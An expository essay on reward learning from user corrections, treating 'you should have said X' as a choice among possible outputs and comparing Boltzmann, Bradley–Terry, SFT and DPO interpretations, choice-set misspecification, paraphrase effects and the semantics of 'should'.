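# What "You Should Have Said X" Reveals: Corrections as Choices Among Possible Outputs

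## What does it mean to treat a correction as a choice?

People correct AI assistants either by telling them "you should have said X instead" or by editing their answers until they are acceptable. Both leave a record of the *original output* (Y), which the assistant produced, and the *corrected output* (X), which the person wanted instead. In reward learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what people want from how they behave, this pair is evidence about the unwritten standard the person used to judge the outputs. Much of the theory comes from robotics, where a correction is usually a push on a moving arm.

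*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which a user gives a writing assistant a short description, the assistant drafts an email, and the user edits the draft if it is unsuitable. The assistant is a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Suppose it drafts three formal paragraphs about moving a meeting, and the user cuts them to two sentences, still formal, and sends the email.

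The cut leaves a learner unsure what the user will want in the next email, which will go to someone else about something else. The user may want all emails short, or only the ones about scheduling. Or the user may have disliked one apology in the second paragraph and cut the rest along with it. The formality is just as ambiguous, since the user may value it or may not have bothered to change it. Misra and colleagues add that the same person may write informally to friends and formally for office reports, so even a correct guess about this email may not apply to the next one.

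They also argue that edits like this one should be of reasonable quality because the user has a stake in the result, whereas labels from hired annotators usually need a quality check. That seems right, but the same stake gives the user a reason to stop editing once the email is good enough, even if it could be better.

The *reward* r is a number that measures how good an output is by the corrector's standard. The assistant is a *policy*, which assigns a probability to every text it might produce for a given prompt. Training changes those probabilities, ideally so that high-reward texts become more likely. This is difficult because the learner cannot see the reward and has to infer it.

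### From a choice to a belief about reward

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed inferring reward from any human behaviour in the same way, by treating the behaviour as a choice from a set of options and assuming that the choice approximately maximises reward. Sometimes the set is explicit, as when an experimenter shows someone two robot movements and asks which is better. Often it is implicit. A person who hits a robot's off switch could have left the robot running, and the robot should learn something from their choice to switch it off.

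The recipe has two parts. The *choice set* $\mathcal{C}$ contains the options the learner assumes the person chose from. The *grounding* $\psi$ maps each option to the output whose reward is used to evaluate it, because many options, such as the sentence "Do not go over the water", have no reward of their own. In the off-switch case, the outputs are *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions that a robot goes through. $\psi$ maps pressing the switch to the trajectory on which the robot stops where it is and stays there, and maps doing nothing to the trajectory the robot was about to carry out.

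Given both ingredients, Jeon and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward:

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*)))}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}$$

Here $c^*$ is the option the person picked. If an option grounds to several possible outputs, their average reward replaces $r(\psi(c))$. They call any feedback that fits this pattern a *reward-rational choice*.

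The parameter β measures how rational the chooser is. At β = 0 every option is equally likely and the choice carries no information about reward. With two options whose rewards differ by one point, the better one has a probability of 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and over 99% at β = 5. As β goes to infinity, only the best option keeps any probability, and the choice turns into a set of hard constraints:

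$$r(\psi(c^*)) \ge r(\psi(c)) \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}$$

A value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves them unchanged, so a learner can use the model to infer only differences between rewards.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from a chooser who *satisfices*, meaning one whose choices fall short of the best available reward by some amount ε on average. Among all the distributions with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann model has the maximum entropy, which means it assumes the least about everything else. A larger ε means a smaller β. In the everyday sense, satisficing also means stopping at the first acceptable option, or at the one that takes least work, but nothing in the formula favours options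 that are easy to reach.

Once there is a probability for each choice under each possible reward, Bayes' rule turns it around:

$$P(r \mid c^*) \propto P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C})\, P(r)$$

For each candidate reward $r$, the learner multiplies the prior belief $P(r)$ by the probability of the observed choice given $r$. If several corrections are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply.

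A toy calculation for the email shows how the update works. Suppose the user cares only about brevity, only about formality, or about both. An email scores one point for each quality it has that the user cares about. The learner starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one third, sets β to 2, and assumes that the long formal Y and the short formal X were the only options. A user who cares only about brevity picks X with probability 0.88, and so does a user who cares about both, because X scores one point more than Y in each case. For a user who cares only about formality, the two emails tie, so the probability is 0.5. After the update, the learner assigns 39% to brevity alone, 39% to both and 22% to formality alone.

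The exact update is simple arithmetic with three hypotheses, but it is often intractable with realistic rewards. In practice, researchers approximate it or settle for the single reward that makes the observed choices most probable.

### One act, three choice sets

For a long time, most robots that gave way to a push kept the same objective afterwards. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes work by Bajcsy, Losey and others that treats the push as evidence of the person's reward, so one push can change later behaviour. Jeon and colleagues include this work in a table of about ten kinds of feedback, which gives the choice set and grounding for each. Three of the rows are relevant to corrections. In the notation below, $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\xi_R$ is the robot's original trajectory, and $\Delta q$ is the displacement caused by a push.

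| Feedback | Options | Grounding | Constraint when β is very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every possible trajectory | the trajectory itself | $r(\xi_D) \ge r(\xi)$ for every $\xi$ |
| Correction | every displacement the person could have applied | $\xi_R$, deformed to fit the displacement | $r(\xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q) \ge r(\xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q')$ for every $\Delta q'$ |
| Improvement | the improved trajectory and the original | the trajectory itself | $r(\xi_{\text{improved}}) \ge r(\xi_R)$ |

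In all three rows, the numerator of the Boltzmann formula is the exponentiated reward of what the person chose. The rows differ in what goes into the denominator.

In the corrections row, the grounding maps a momentary push to a whole trajectory, the one closest to the original that keeps the same start and end and passes through the displaced point. The matrix A defines "closest" in a way that ties neighbouring moments together, so the whole path bends smoothly instead of spiking at the instant of the push. The learner uses closeness to the original to work out which trajectory a push stands for, but not to work out how probable the push was. Two pushes that lead to equally good paths are therefore equally probable in this model, even if one takes far more effort.

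Jeon and colleagues illustrate the rows with a small grid world in which a robot has to get past a rug to a goal. The reward has three parts: staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. The learner finds out only about the ways in which the options differ. When a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the learner can rule out rewards on which walking over the rug is good, but it learns nothing about the goal. A demonstration also rules out rewards on which the goal is bad, because the demonstrator could have gone somewhere else. A correction gives the learner much the same information as a demonstration, but none about the goal, because every path that a push could have produced ends there.

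The same thing happens with the email. If the learner assumes that the user chose among four emails, long or short and formal or casual (a small version of the demonstrations row), the belief in "both" rises to 47% with the same edit and the same β. Brevity alone and formality alone get about 27% each. When the only options were X and Y, the formality that the user kept gave the learner no evidence. With four options, it is exactly as much evidence as the cutting, because the user could have sent a short casual email and did not. If the options are Y and the emails that differ from it in one way, roughly as in the corrections row, the figures are 41% for both, 37% for brevity and 22% for formality. The learner therefore reaches three different beliefs about the reason for the same edit, depending on the options it assumes. An implicit choice set is a guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that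 a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

The word "correction" also doesn't settle which row applies. In the 2015 work on robot manipulation that supplies the improvements row, Jain and colleagues had people provide a better trajectory, then updated the reward as if that trajectory were a demonstration, but with only one small step towards it. Jeon and colleagues point out that it is equally natural to read the same data as a comparison between two options. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the 2020 formalism and speak of "corrections" throughout, but their likelihood is the two-option one from the improvements row. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) surveys earlier work that treats physical corrections as partial demonstrations, as deliberate actions that reveal the objective, and as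 preferences for the new trajectory over the old.

Larian and colleagues compared which rewards remained possible after five pieces of feedback in a small simulated environment. Demonstrations left the smallest set, because each one implies many constraints at once, whereas a correction implies only one under their two-option likelihood. With unlimited feedback, free comparisons between trajectories narrowed the rewards most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations. The advantage of demonstrations on a small budget depends on the learner's assumption that a demonstration beats every alternative. If the person settled for one that was merely good enough, some of the constraints are false, and the learner confidently rules out the true reward.

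### From trajectories to text

The email example applies a theory about trajectories to texts. This is an interpretation that Jeon and colleagues do not make. Their paper lists physical corrections and language in separate rows of a table, and has no row for "you should have said X".

The language row covers instructions such as "Avoid the rug". The options are the instructions the person might have given, and each instruction grounds to all the trajectories consistent with it, which are equally likely in the simplest version. "You should have said X" shares features with both this row and the row for pushes, but belongs to neither. It is a sentence, like an instruction, but it names one particular output, while an instruction usually leaves many open. Like a push, it is a reaction to something the assistant has already done.

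Parts of this framework apply easily to text. A text can have a reward just as a trajectory can, and when a user edits a whole draft into X, the grounding is trivial because X stands for itself. The smooth deformation has no clear counterpart. A push at one moment bends the rest of the path, while an edit to one sentence leaves the others unchanged, including any that the user would also have changed with more time. Spoken corrections raise a further problem, because the X in "you should have said Tuesday" is a single word. Somebody has to decide which full answer it stands for before its reward can be assessed.

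None of this rules out the transfer. Jeon and colleagues offer their formalism as a recipe for new kinds of feedback, in which one specifies the options and the grounding, then derives the likelihood. (They also treat the decision to give one kind of feedback rather than another as a choice of the same sort.) There are at least three plausible ways to apply the recipe to a correction of text, all of which take the prompt as fixed.

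On the **optimal reading**, X is the best of all possible outputs, up to noise. This is the demonstrations row with texts for trajectories:

$$P(X \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(X))}{\sum_{X'} \exp(\beta\, r(X'))}$$

The sum runs over every text the person could have written and counts Y like any other, so the learner would draw the same conclusion if the assistant had written something else.

On the **improvement reading**, X is only better than Y:

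$$P(X \succ Y \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(X))}{\exp(\beta\, r(X)) + \exp(\beta\, r(Y))} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(X) - r(Y)]\big)$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The full expression is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. As β grows large, it reduces to the single constraint $r(X) \ge r(Y)$. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) takes a similar relative view of corrections to robots, and reports that 876 corrections from real users were effective training data without the assumption that any of them was optimal.

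On the **nearest-fix reading**, X is a change to Y that was cheap to make and good enough. One simple way to write this is to charge the corrector for effort:

$$P(X \mid r, Y) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, r(X) - \lambda\, d(Y, X)\big)$$

The term $d(Y, X)$ is the *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn Y into X, and λ sets the weight of each edit. This effort penalty is an addition to the 2020 formalism, which does not include one in its likelihood for corrections. With λ = 0, the expression reduces to the optimal reading. There is some reason to think that people do take effort into account. In the user study in *OmniScribble* (2026), which concerns a tool for making animated sketches with AI help, participants often accepted imperfect proposals when the result was practical enough and further refinement was not worth the wait. The study involved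 only eight people, and their task was drawing, so it is a reason to consider this reading but only weak evidence for it.

### Two ways to train on a correction

A developer rarely computes any of these likelihoods. The developer has a language model and a set of corrections, and two methods of training the model on them are common.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to make given target texts more probable. It uses the same next-word objective as the model's original training, but on chosen pairs of prompt and answer, and it normally counts only the answer. For a correction the target is X, so training maximises

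$$\log \pi(X \mid \text{prompt})$$

averaged over the data, where π is the policy. Y plays no part.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains on pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, and it measures both against a *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. With X preferred to Y, the loss to minimise is

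$$-\log \sigma\left(\kappa \log \frac{\pi(X \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(X \mid \text{prompt})} - \kappa \log \frac{\pi(Y \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid \text{prompt})}\right)$$

The weight κ sets how strongly training holds the policy near the reference. (Rafailov and colleagues call this weight β, which here denotes the rationality parameter.) They show that if a policy is the best trade-off between high reward and staying near the reference, the reward of an output must equal κ times the logarithm of its probability ratio (policy over reference), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The loss uses the Bradley–Terry model again, with this expression substituted for the reward. The prompt term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore fit a reward through the policy's own probabilities, without training a separate reward model.

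Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning on targets gives the model a specific response to learn, while preference methods show it what a better response looks like and which ones to avoid. He also reports that DPO and its variants perform slightly worse than full reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a reward) in several comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use these methods widely because they are simple.

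Misra and colleagues apply both methods to the same edits. The two-sentence email can serve as an SFT target because they consider it a reasonable sample of what the user wants. It can also be the winner in a DPO pair, with the three paragraphs as the loser. They consider this option because users may improve a draft only partially, which leaves X some way from the best answer. They also propose training the assistant to reduce the edit distance between Y and X, which is zero when the user changes nothing. In this third method, X is used only to measure how much work Y left for the user.

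## Which outputs was the corrector choosing among?

In the email example, the learner could compute the denominator of the Boltzmann formula because it had a list of the four possible drafts. In a real correction, the learner sees only Y and X and has to assume what else the corrector could have written. At least five assumptions are plausible for text, and they imply very different things about the drafts the corrector passed over.

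### Five candidate sets

The smallest possible set of options contains only X and Y, as in the improvement reading. Choosing X then implies nothing directly about a third draft. The learner can still generalise, since if it comes to believe that this user likes brevity, it will score every short email higher.

At the other extreme, the set contains every possible text, and choosing X counts against all the others, including a casual version and one that proposes a phone call instead. Misra and colleagues come close to this in their theoretical analysis, which treats the user's edit as a draw from a distribution over all texts. The distribution can depend on the draft, so it can favour small changes. But they also assume that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some minimum probability of writing the best answer. A user who only trims drafts violates that assumption whenever the best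 email is not a trimmed version of Y.

A user who is correcting Y may consider only the texts that a few edits would produce. Choosing X then shows that the user prefers it to those texts, such as a version with one sentence cut or a friendlier greeting, but not whether they prefer it to a complete rewrite. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) gives an example in which an agent wrongly infers that a user likes a question-and-answer style, and summarises an encyclopedia article on hot dogs in that style. The user actually wants a style for young children, and edits the summary to suit them but keeps the questions and answers. A learner that assumes the user chose among all texts would conclude that the user wanted the question-and-answer format, whereas one that assumes small edits would not, provided that removing the format would have taken a rewrite.

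*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) has an example that suggests a fourth set, the options that occurred to the person. A shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice a cheaper pack that holds more. An observer who assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. By the same logic, an email that never occurred to the user should not count as rejected. This set fits the idea of a choice best, but a log of corrections doesn't record it.

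Taken literally, "you should have said X" means that X is better than the other drafts the assistant could have produced. On that reading, the correction shows which of the learner's own habits to favour. It is hard to say which outputs the assistant could have produced, since a language model gives some probability to almost any string. X may also be very unlikely to come from the assistant, for instance when the user adds a change of room that the assistant had no way of knowing about. In ordinary preference data both answers usually come from the model, but Misra and colleagues point out that in edit data only the original answer, Y, does.

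Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, keep both texts within the assistant's reach by having the model revise its own answer in line with a user's comment. They show that such pairs fit the Bradley–Terry model with the reward

$$r(\text{text}) = \log \frac{\pi^+(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi^-(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

where $\pi^+$ is the model revising with the comment in view and $\pi^-$ is the model without it. Every text the model could write therefore gets a score, whether or not it ever appeared in a pair. The score reflects the model's understanding of the comment, though, and the user never checks the revised text.

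### What X stands for

As well as a set of possible corrections, the learner needs a grounding, which specifies the outputs each correction stands for. Text allows at least three groundings. X can stand for that exact string, for any paraphrase of it, or for every output that shares the property the user changed.

*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that drafts outreach plans and emails, and uses a language model to summarise each edit the user makes. In one sample summary, the user changed "Best regards," to "Thanks," in an email to Jack about available dates. If the user was choosing an exact string, the correction means that this email should have ended with "Thanks,". If any paraphrase would do, "Many thanks," would have been fine too. If the user was choosing a property, they might like casual sign-offs, short ones, or ones that express gratitude. "Thanks," is shorter and more casual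 than "Best regards," and expresses more gratitude, so one edit isn't enough to tell which property the user prefers.

The summary also records the occasion, which raises the question of whether the lesson applies to Jack, to emails about dates or to every email the user sends. Suppose the learner considers only "thanks for Jack" and "thanks for everyone", at 50% each. Both hypotheses make the observed edit equally probable, so the probabilities don't change, and evidence about scope has to come from another email. If the next email goes to somebody else and the user leaves its "Best regards" sign-off unchanged, the probability of "thanks for Jack" rises to 81%. This assumes β = 2, one point for the preferred sign-off, indifference outside the lesson's scope, and a choice between only those two sign-offs. It also assumes that the user would have bothered to change the sign-off if they preferred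 the other one.

The scope of a correction can depend on something the learner never sees. In the experiments in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), GPT-4 plays a user whose preference depends on the document's source, and the agent is not told the source. A lesson drawn from an edit can therefore be right for one kind of document and wrong for another.

Models can apply feedback too widely even when the user states its scope. Stephan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants no emojis in emails to their boss, and find that putting this kind of feedback in the prompt also changes answers it doesn't apply to. They instead generate three kinds of prompt for training. If a user wants only code in reply to Python questions, a request to write a queue in Python is in scope, a question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope, and a question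 about whether Python or Julia is more popular is "near-scope", because it resembles an in-scope prompt but its answer shouldn't change. They apply DPO to the in-scope prompts, and use SFT on the rest to preserve the model's original answers. The trained model followed the feedback about as well as a prompted one and overgeneralised 30% less. The models date from early 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed since. A bare "you should have said X" is presumably harder to apply correctly, since it states no scope.

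A request that describes the desired change can avoid some of this ambiguity. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) uses a language model to break edit requests into requirements, each with a target and a change, and instructs it not to add anything the request leaves open. A request for "more concrete" text therefore doesn't become a requirement to name a project. By contrast, "You should have said X" supplies every detail of an acceptable answer without indicating which details matter.

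Broad groundings carry their own risk, because "all short emails" includes a one-word email. Jeon and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. A person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so, which means the instructions a person didn't give help to interpret the one they gave. Similarly, a user who wanted a one-word email could have cut the draft to one word. The learner can infer that the user didn't want this only if the one-word email is in the choice set, so the set and the grounding have to be chosen together.

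Another way to find out which property matters is to ask the user. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) addresses the same problem, that a person's choices can fit several different preferences. Its method describes possible dimensions of preference in plain language and lets people edit what the model has inferred about them. In two experiments, one on moral dilemmas (450 people) and one on choosing films (449 people), these edits improved the model's predictions of unseen choices. Neither experiment involved corrections of text, but a user who has just shortened an email could easily say whether they want all their emails short.

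### The paraphrase problem

Suppose two answers are equally good: X, which moves the meeting to Thursday, and an alternative that replaces it with a phone call. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 1/2. Now suppose the learner's list contains the phone-call answer in nine wordings, all as good as X:

$$P(X) = \frac{e^{\beta r}}{e^{\beta r} + 9\,e^{\beta r}} = \frac{1}{10}$$

The user's tastes are the same as before, and so is the value of β, which cancels. Only the list has changed.

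The model behaves like this because each option adds its own term to the denominator, however closely it resembles the others. The odds between any two options depend only on their rewards, so a new option takes probability from all the existing ones in proportion. That is reasonable when the options are distinct. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the model to work on choices among discrete alternatives and argues that it does not suit robot trajectories, which shade into one another. Texts also have many near-duplicates, though they aren't continuous in the same way.

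This matters for learning as well as prediction. Suppose the learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses: that the user is indifferent between Thursday and the phone call, or that Thursday is worth one point more. With β at 2 and one wording of each answer, seeing X raises the probability of the second hypothesis to 64%. With nine wordings of the phone call, it rises to 82%, because the learner treats X as chosen over nine alternatives. If the Thursday answer has the nine wordings instead, including X, the probability reaches only 52%. Bobu and colleagues describe the same pattern in trajectories: the Boltzmann learner learns too much from a choice with few similar alternatives and too little from a choice with many.

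A sentence can have many valid corrections. In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) asked crowd workers to correct 52 sentences of at most 15 words by language learners, changing only what was necessary. From the answers, they estimated that a sentence has about 1,351 corrections on average. Many are rare, but other workers judged even the rarest to be valid 78% of the time. In "This is especially to people who are overseas", one expert annotator changed "to" to "true for" and another changed it to "relevant to". A learning system that takes X as an exact string and assumes that the corrector compared it with every other possible output would treat over a thousand acceptable answers as rejected.

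In the same data, people don't spread their choices evenly over the valid corrections. On average, only one or two corrections per sentence have a probability of 10% or more, and together these account for 37% of the total probability. A reward that measured only validity would make all valid corrections equally probable, so it wouldn't reproduce this concentration.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy, which they call LESS, divides each option's weight by how much it resembles the whole set. Written for text, with $s$ as a measure of similarity:

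$$P(X) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(X))}{\sum_{X'} s(X, X')}$$

Suppose $s$ is 1 between paraphrases (and between a text and itself) and 0 otherwise. Then each of the nine wordings counts for one ninth, X returns to 1/2, and the learner's belief after seeing X is 64% in all three versions of the example.

"LESS is More" tested the idea by asking people online to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same left-hand route and three similar routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of them would go left, LESS predicted 47.5%, and 41% did. This result is closer to LESS's prediction, but only 37 people contributed to the comparison, and the extra routes may have drawn a few people to the right.

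Evidence that LESS improves learning is more mixed. In simulations, as expected, each model recovered the reward better when the simulated people behaved as that model assumed. A learner that can't list every possible trajectory has to sample alternatives, so the researchers used demonstrations from 12 people with a real robot arm to test how much the conclusions changed from one random sample to another. In one task, LESS gave more stable conclusions from a single demonstration when the samples held 100 trajectories or fewer. But when the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS gave less stable results than the other model.

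A learner can avoid the problem for a single correction by comparing only X and Y, but duplicates can still distort a reward fitted to a whole dataset. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study the standard method of fitting one reward to many people's pairwise choices. They prove that adding a near-copy of an existing answer can change the result substantially. The method ranks answers by their average rate of winning against all the others, so if an answer usually loses to a rival, copies of that rival lower its average. In a demonstration with model-written descriptions of Paris and simulated annotators with different tastes, adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art. A version of the method that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours kept the rewards roughly stable. The researchers note that the demonstration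 does not show how common the problem is in practice.

All these remedies depend on the measure of similarity, which is hard to choose for corrections. Procaccia and colleagues assume that similar answers have similar rewards, but someone who corrects Y by inserting "not" produces a nearly identical text with a very different reward. A measure based on wording would treat X and Y as almost the same option, even though the difference between them is the reason for the correction.

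### When the learner assumes the wrong set

Freedman and colleagues studied what happens when the learner's choice set differs from the person's. They sort these mismatches by whether the learner's set lies inside the person's set, contains it or partly overlaps it, and by whether the best option in the two sets combined was available to the person. They exclude cases where the person picks something outside the learner's set, because the learner would notice the mismatch at once, and this leaves five classes.

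| Class | Learner's set, compared with the person's | Best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | smaller, and inside it | in both sets | 0.04 |
| A2 | larger, and contains it | in both sets | −0.04 |
| A3 | partly overlaps it | in both sets | −0.001 |
| B2 | larger, and contains it | only in the learner's set | 0.228 |
| B3 | partly overlaps it | only in the learner's set | 2.059 |

The numbers come from simulations in four grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, with patches of lava and a goal. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of sets in each world. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set, and the learner inferred the reward twice, once with the correct set and once with the wrong one. *Regret* is the true reward the robot loses by acting on the belief from the wrong set. A negative value means the wrong set helped.

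The median regret was zero in every class, so assuming the wrong set of routes often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. The mean for B3 was high because of a few very bad outcomes, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In the most extreme version, the person picks the better of two bad routes, but the learner assumes a set in which every other route is better than the one picked. It therefore treats the worst route in that set as the person's favourite and infers that the person likes lava and long journeys.

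Errors in A1 and A2 cancel out on average when they are equally likely in both directions. If the best option is in both sets, the person picks it whichever set they have, so the learner sees the same choice. Suppose the robot does worse when the learner assumes set S than when it assumes set T. Then assuming S when the truth is T produces positive regret, and assuming T when the truth is S produces negative regret of the same size. If both mistakes are equally likely, the average regret is zero. The same argument applies to A3, because swapping the sets in an A3 case gives another A3 case. The errors may not cancel out if a designer always errs in the same direction.

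A learner may assume the corrector chose among all possible texts when the corrector considered only small edits. The learner's set then contains the corrector's, so the error is A2 or B2. It is A2 if the best text is a small edit, as when the draft was fine except for a wrong date, and B2 if the best text would have taken a rewrite.

Both can happen with the meeting email. Suppose the learner knows that the user wants brevity, and gives one third each to a taste for formality, a taste for casualness and no preference about tone. The user considers leaving the long formal draft alone, shortening it or making it casual, but never thinks of doing both, and shortens it. With β at 2, this is what the learner concludes:

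| Options the learner assumes | Likes formality | No preference | Likes casualness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three the user considered | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| Those three and a short casual email | 59% | 33% | 8% |

If the user likes formality, X is the best of the four emails, and the longer list moves the learner towards the truth (A2). If the user likes casual emails, the best one is the email they never considered, and the longer list moves the learner away from the truth (B2). Freedman and colleagues built a similar case in a fifth grid world, where the person considers only routes that end at the goal and so overlooks a route that avoids the lava. The learner wrongly assumed that the person had rejected that route, and this single error produced a regret of 0.666.

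A learner that assumes the corrector chose only between X and Y makes the reverse mistake if the corrector considered more options. Every option in the learner's set was also in the corrector's, so the learner's set can't contain a better text that the corrector missed, and both B classes are impossible. B3 becomes possible if a developer treats X as preferred to new drafts from the assistant. For example, a developer might compare each X from last year's corrections with ten drafts from a newer, better model. The corrector never saw those drafts, and all ten may be better than X. If X really is better than Y, including Y in the comparison rules out the most extreme case, where every alternative is better than X.

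Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less. Their evidence comes from random sets, which they acknowledge are unrealistic, and simulated people who always pick their best option. For text the advice seems less safe, because people editing a draft probably overlook better rewrites, and a large set then leads to B2 rather than A2. A learner that assumes a limited set can also discover its mistake when someone picks an option outside it, but one that assumes the set of all texts gets no such warning, because every correction falls inside that set.

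## What follows if X is the best possible output?

The optimal reading assumes that X is the best of all possible texts, up to noise. This is a strong assumption, but the phrase "you should have said X" gives it some support, because many linguists and philosophers explain "should" in terms of what is best.

### What "should have" means

*‘Ought’ and Resolution Semantics* (Cariani 2013) sets out the standard account of "ought" before criticising it. On that account, "You ought to clean your room" is true if you clean your room in every ideal situation among those the context makes relevant. Silk (2012) treats "should" and "ought" alike and contrasts both with the stronger "must". If the account also covers corrections, "you should have said X" is true when the assistant says X in every ideal version of the exchange.

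"Should" also seems to need alternatives. Hohaus, Weingartz and Boomars (2024) imagine that the A-line is the only train to Harlem. Telling someone who wants to go there by train that they "should" take the A-line then sounds odd, whereas "must" sounds fine. Hohaus and colleagues use von Fintel and Iatridou's (2008) approach, in which "must" concerns all the acceptable situations and "should" only the best of them by some further measure. A user who says "you should have said X" would then concede that other emails were acceptable and claim that X was the best of those.

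This evidence about the present tense may not fully apply to the past tense. "You must have said X" expresses a guess about what happened, so English speakers also use "you should have said X" when only one answer was right, such as when correcting a date.

On Cariani's own account, context supplies a list of options, a ranking of them, and a benchmark that separates permissible options from impermissible ones. "You ought to do A" is true if each option is either a way of doing A or a way of not doing A, every top-ranked option is a way of doing A, and every way of doing A meets the benchmark. Suppose Jenny can run, walk, swim or drive to school, running ranks highest, and only driving falls below the benchmark. Then it is true that she ought to run and false that she ought to walk, although walking is permissible.

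By the same test, "you should have said X" implies that nothing else on the list is as good as X, though not that Y was unacceptable. This is almost never true if each wording is a separate option, because a good email nearly always has an equally good paraphrase. Cariani suggests that the relevant options are the coarsest ones that the agent's salient goals, values and desires distinguish. For example, walking in a red dress and walking in a blue one are the same option unless the agent has some reason to care about the colour. If we use the corrector's concerns instead, paraphrases that make no difference to the corrector count as one option, so X no longer has to be better than its equally good paraphrases. But a learner can't build its list this way without already knowing what the corrector cares about.

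The list also limits what a vaguer correction covers. Cariani notes that "you ought to feed your pets" is true even though some ways of feeding them, such as giving them poison, are impermissible. It is true because nobody is considering poison. On this account, "you should have kept it short" can be true without endorsing a one-word email, even though a broad grounding would allow one.

Something true of a whole answer may not be true of its parts. Cariani discusses a case from Jackson and Pargetter in which Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. It seems true that he ought to accept and write the review, but false that he ought to accept. Similarly, a user might say "you should have offered a phone call and given my number" when offering a call without the number would have been worse than the original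 email draft. A learner that took only the offer from this correction would make the next email worse.

On the standard account, by contrast, if Procrastinate ought to accept and write, then he ought to accept, because every situation in which he does both is one in which he accepts. Dowell and Bronfman, in *Flexible Contextualism, Contrastivism, Inheritance, and Iffy ‘Ought’s*, argue that the puzzles don't require giving up this principle, and that Cariani's rejection of it creates new puzzles. On Boylan's later account, "ought" concerns the best answers to a question that context supplies. For the meeting email, the question might be how long it should have been, or what tone it should have had. The disagreement affects which parts of X a learner may generalise from, but on all of these accounts X is best only relative to what the context makes relevant.

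Tying "should" so closely to "best" also faces an old objection, that the best action can go beyond what a person should do. Separate, personal apologies to every guest might have been the best way to move the meeting, but it doesn't follow that the assistant should have drafted them.

"You should have said X" therefore supports only the claim that X is the best of the few options the speaker has in mind. The optimal reading extends that claim to all possible texts. A user who edits a draft without comment hasn't said "should", so the edit doesn't support even the narrower claim.

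### From the best output to supervised fine-tuning

Suppose a learner accepts the optimal reading anyway, and has a log of prompts with one correction $X_i$ for each. It looks for the reward that makes those corrections most probable, which means maximising

$$\sum_i \Big[\beta\, r(X_i) - \log \sum_{X'} \exp\big(\beta\, r(X')\big)\Big]$$

where the inner sum runs over every possible text for the i-th prompt. The first term favours rewards that score the corrections highly. The second penalises rewards that score other texts highly too. When β is very large, only the hard constraints remain: each $X_i$ must score at least as high as every other text.

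With the four meeting emails, each correction gives three constraints. For real texts, the inner sum has too many terms to compute directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows $50{,}000^{60}$ texts of 60 words.

A language model avoids the sum because it normalises over the vocabulary each time it assigns probabilities to the next word given the words so far, which makes the probabilities of all complete texts add up to one. The learner can therefore replace the whole Boltzmann expression with $\pi(X)$, and each term in the formula above becomes $\log \pi(X_i)$.

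Maximising the sum of these is exactly SFT on the corrections. We can fit the policy directly instead of the reward, because any policy that gives every text some probability corresponds to a reward, $r(X) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(X)$ plus a constant for each prompt. So a learner should use SFT if it believes that each X is a noisy attempt at the best possible text.

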